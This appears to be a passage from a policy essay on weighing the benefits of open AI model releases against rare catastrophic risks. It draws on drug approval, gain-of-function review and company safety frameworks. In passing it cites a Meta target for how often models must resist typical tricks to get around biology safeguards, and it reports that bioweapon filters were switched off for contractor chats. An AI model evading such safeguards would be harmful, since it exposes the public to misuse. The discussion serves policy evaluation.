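A certain 1,000 deaths a year and a 0.1% annual chance of a million deaths have the same expected toll, but the rare disaster is much harder to learn about. If the company publishes the weights, there is a 99% chance that no attack happens in the first ten years. The company could then point to thousands of lives saved and no attacks, even though publishing was a bad bet. At 95% confidence, ten years without an attack would rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 such years. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence about rare disasters, and estimates have to come from studying how an attack would work.

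The size of the harm is also uncertain, and the worst cases dominate the average. If one such attack in 100 killed 100 million people instead of a million, the average death toll would be about two million, and the expected harm would double to nearly 2,000 deaths a year.

A critic could abuse this reasoning, because a big enough imagined disaster outweighs any benefit. One defence is to require an account of how the disaster would happen. Meta includes a catastrophe in its framework only if its experts can identify a causal pathway to it and define a scenario they can simulate. This filter is sensible, but it misses harms that nobody has thought of, and Meta concedes in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat.

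Another response to extreme harm is to set a limit on risk beyond which benefits are no longer weighed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two families of international standards that differ on this point. General standards for managing organisations define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. Safety standards define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety standards for frontier AI because protecting life is the main aim. An AI policy based on those standards has no obvious place for a benefit claim.

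A ceiling on risk can block a release that is expected to save more lives than it takes. Suppose a regulator bars any release that adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a million deaths. A model that adds 0.05 points would cause 500 expected deaths a year. If it really would save 5,000 lives a year, barring it loses a net 4,500 lives a year on average. The ceiling is easier to defend when the risk estimates are poor or the harm would be beyond recovery, as with a pandemic that brought down governments as well as killing people.

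The sum also leaves out whether the company can undo the release. In the example, suppose the 0.1% is an average of two equally likely possibilities, 0.02% and 0.18%. In the safer case publishing gains 640 lives a year, and in the more dangerous case it loses 960. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the world would be stuck with whichever case is true. If the company could withdraw the model, it could run it for a year, find out which case it was in and stop if it was the dangerous one. It would lose an expected 160 lives in that year but gain an average of 320 in every later one. A release that fails the sum can therefore still be worth trying if the company can reverse it and expects to learn something. The company would have to learn from uplift studies and from attempts at misuse that it catches, not by waiting for attacks. Withdrawal also hurts people who have come to rely on a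 service, as the clinics in Western North found when their drone centre closed.

Finally, the people who gain are often not the people at risk. Suppose all 840 people saved live in one country of 20 million, and an attack would kill people around the world in proportion to population. The country's share of the 1,000 expected deaths is about 2.5 a year, so approving the release would be sensible from its government's point of view. Everyone else would bear the other 997.5 deaths and gain nothing. The company is in much the same position as that government. The opposite mistake is also possible. A rich country whose patients already have good doctors bears some of the risk and gets little of the benefit, so it may block a release that would help the poor. A decision made by one government or company will therefore tend to err toward its own interests, even if the arithmetic is correct.

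### Drug approval

Medicine has long dealt with benefit claims from interested parties. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must state which disease it treats and in which patients, then show in well-controlled trials that it works. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although the company behind each one thought it promising enough to test.

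The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a drug's benefits against its risks by judgement rather than by a single calculation. It accepts severe side effects from a drug for a fatal cancer that it would not accept from a headache pill. But it judges the benefit from measured results, which the company must produce.

Since 1992 the agency has also had a provisional route called accelerated approval, which it created when people with AIDS were dying while trials ran. This route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate outcome, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. Companies have to renew the European Union's version, conditional authorisation, every year.

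Provisional approval works only if someone enforces the follow-up. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, the drug did not reduce premature births. Makena still stayed on sale until 2023, so pregnant women kept taking a drug that probably did nothing. A 2022 law now lets the FDA require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

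The results from Nairobi's clinics resemble a surrogate outcome. Fewer errors in clinicians' notes are reasonably likely to lead to healthier patients, and they would justify a provisional expansion with a trial attached. But the comparison with drugs fails in two ways. Most of a drug's risk falls on the patient who takes it, who can weigh it against the benefit, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no such choice. A regulator can also take a drug off the market, which nobody can do with published weights.

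### The American assessment of dangerous virus research

A closer parallel is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Supporters say it helps them recognise dangerous natural strains and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that a modified virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. As with AI, any harm would fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision.

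The Obama administration paused federal funding for some gain-of-function (GOF) research in October 2014 and asked an outside advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to recommend a policy. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific won a $1.1 million contract to assess the research's risks and benefits, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

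Gryphon's study took eight months and covered modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, presented the results in the slides *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* and divided the work into accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Gryphon estimated marginal risk, the change in risk compared with research on unmodified strains. This was the right quantity because laboratories that handle natural flu already pose some danger.

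Casagrande called the assessment of accidents quantitative and the assessment of deliberate misuse semi-quantitative, but gave the assessment of benefits no such label. A laboratory's accident rate can be estimated from past accidents, but no one has a record of the pandemics that a particular experiment prevented, so the board had to compare a numerical estimate of accident risk with a description of the benefits.

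The process had strengths that AI companies could copy. In the NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), the board's working group considered existing policy, ethics and the views of interested groups alongside the risk and benefit assessment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned the ethical analysis separately, according to NSABB (2016), so questions of fairness didn't have to fit into the risk figures. At the meeting where Gryphon presented its results, the board asked whether specific risks or benefits were "over- or understated" (NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Studies*, 2016).

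Gryphon Scientific's report received less scrutiny from outside. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on its roughly one thousand pages. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) therefore covers only the chapter on accidents. That was a reasonable choice for one critic with so little time, but if other critics make the same choice, nobody checks the claimed benefits.

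In December 2017 the US health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review of experiments likely to create or use a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to judge that the benefits to society justified the risks, and that no equally effective method could answer the same question at lower risk. The second requirement tests whether the benefit depends on the riskier method, and frontier AI companies have nothing quite like it. The department's committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics suspected that too few reached it. In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. In more than ten years, through several changes of rules, the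 government never quantified the benefits.

### How AI companies' safety frameworks treat benefits

Benefits play a small part in AI companies' safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine elements that many share, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights. Weighing benefits isn't one of the nine. Individual policies do mention benefits, and Meta's and Anthropic's describe in the most detail how a benefit might affect a decision.

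Meta wrote in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (February 2025) that its framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing". In the framework's "Benefits assessment" section, Meta (2025) called quantifying benefits "an imperfect science" because benefits emerge gradually, other factors also influence the results of research, and deciding how much an economic gain matters to society is partly subjective. These points are true, but the section then goes straight to Meta's belief that it can preserve the benefits while keeping risk at an appropriate level. It has no method for estimating a benefit and no example of one.

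The version that Meta adopted in April 2026 has almost the same text, except that "tremendous potential for benefits" is now "potential for benefits". The rules around it changed more. In 2025, a model that reached the "high" risk threshold was labeled "Do not release". The label is now "Deploy with mitigations", which means that Meta can release the model once tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta also removed from the section on thresholds its promise to consider benefits for models below the critical threshold.

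Meta's framework is far more specific about harms than benefits. An outcome counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Benefits face no such condition. Meta also sets numerical targets for safeguards. One illustrative target is that a model should refuse or safely answer dangerous biology questions at least 80% of the time in a test, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. These figures measure how a model behaves in a test, not how many people it might hurt, but they can be checked. The closest Meta comes to this for benefits is a promise to study rigorously how much models with strong hacking abilities help defenders compared with attackers. If Meta publishes such a study, it would measure benefit and harm on the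 same scale.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by requiring a judgement. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each must include a "risk-benefit determination" that explains whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risks. A separate analysis of benefits is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and is defending its decision partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to that risk. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

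This is a good rule because it requires the most justification where the risk is greatest. But the benefits that Anthropic may count there include its own mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. The equivalent part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is titled "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company". A company at the frontier may well make the industry safer, but that claim is about the company's influence and is even harder to test than a claim about patients. It also supports every possible release, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

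Neither company's policy quantifies benefits. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) said its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it made no matching promise for benefits. According to the investor news site Webull, Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test" but acknowledged that this could change.

Anthropic writes these reports itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes them as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company will ask them to make their commentary public. They are to examine whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risks further. The list doesn't mention benefits,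 although a reviewer could raise them when assessing the reasoning. Since April 2026 the trust has had the power to request such a review. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. The blogger still praised the company for disclosing a good deal that it could have withheld.

### Rules for evidence, and the case against them

A company that wants a benefit to count should state the outcome, the comparison and the date before the release. For example, it could predict that by December 2028, deaths of children under five within 30 days of a visit will be at least 5% lower in 500 clinics that have the tool than in 500 that get it a year later. That prediction could turn out false, unlike "Our model will help millions of people." The Kilkari trial was informative because the researchers had said in advance that they were looking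 for a gain of five percentage points in exclusive breastfeeding. The drone service that Ghana's government hired for emergencies became a supply chain, so the two sides could argue for years about whether it had worked.

Meta's reasons for avoiding numbers are the strongest objection to a rule that counts only measured benefits. A general-purpose model may help with thousands of tasks, and its most valuable result may be a discovery that proves useful in ten years. Such a rule would make every general model look worse than it is and so favour narrow tools.

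The harms of a general model are as varied as its benefits, and companies still assess them by sampling. Meta picks a limited set of threat scenarios, tests its models on those, and accepts that the set is incomplete. It could do the same with benefit scenarios, starting with the uses its announcements promote. If a company measured five of these and they delivered a tenth of what it had forecast, it should also cut its forecasts for the uses nobody measured. Unmeasured benefits would still count in the comparison, but as discounted estimates with a wide range.

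Evaluation should also be independent. The evaluator should be able to choose or approve the outcome measured, see the raw data and publish without permission. These conditions matter more than whether the company pays for the evaluation. OpenAI paid for the Nairobi study, which was still careful. AI companies could provide some of this independence with little extra work by adding benefits to what their outside reviewers examine.

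Some defenders of release will reasonably object that this is lopsided, because risk claims are often weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

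Individual risk findings can also be fragile. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that its best model posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Six months later, Anthropic raised its estimate of one catastrophic risk and disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

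These weak findings understated the danger, or at least left out facts that made it look worse, so poor evidence of risk does not mean the risk is low. If someone estimates the added harm at anywhere from 100 to 5,000 deaths a year, a benefit of 840 lives can't settle the matter, however well it is measured. Claims of benefit and risk should be held to the same standard. Critics should also state in advance what they expect to happen and by when, and their forecasts should count for less if their earlier warnings did not come true. For rare disasters that record will be short, so their forecasts should cover intermediate steps, such as whether novices with the model can complete a difficult laboratory procedure.

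The remaining rule is to widen a release as evidence comes in. In the invented example, suppose the company first gives its medical model to vetted hospitals, and this limited release provides 20% of the benefit and adds 1% of the risk. It would save 168 lives a year, with 10 expected deaths, whereas publishing the weights would cause more deaths than it prevented.

A trial in those hospitals then shows that the effect is real, which raises the benefit of publishing from 840 lives to 1,200, against 1,000 expected deaths. Publishing is now better than no release, but vetted access is still better than publishing. The vetted hospitals would by then be saving 240 lives for the same 10 deaths, a net gain of 230, compared with 200 for publishing. Going from vetted access to publication would save 960 more lives and cause 990 more deaths. Each wider release therefore has to be better than the step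 before it, not just better than no release.

One objection to requiring strict proof is that people die during the delay. This is the most serious objection because it has happened before. People with AIDS died waiting for drugs that worked, and the FDA changed its rules because activists made this argument. Anyone weighing a benefit against a risk should also count the harm from delay, which may be large for a model that nothing else can replace.

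Evidence needn't take years, however. In March 2020 British researchers began RECOVERY, a randomised trial of existing drugs in hospital patients with COVID-19. Within about three months it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA had by then authorised for emergency use in hospitals, didn't help. The trial moved that fast because it recruited thousands of patients, required very little paperwork and measured one indisputable outcome, whether the patient was alive after 28 days. A company hosting an AI model with millions of users could get results on that scale even faster by first giving a feature to a random half of clinics.

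Staging also weakens the objection considerably, because patients in the early stages benefit while the evidence is collected. Meta's framework already names the stages: use inside the company, access for a small set of vetted outsiders, wide release in its products, and open weights. At present, Meta uses evidence about risk to decide when a model may move to the next stage. It could also use evidence about benefit, and each approval could lapse after a year unless the company publishes the results it promised, as a conditional drug authorisation does in Europe. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the company would have to publish the results before that last stage.
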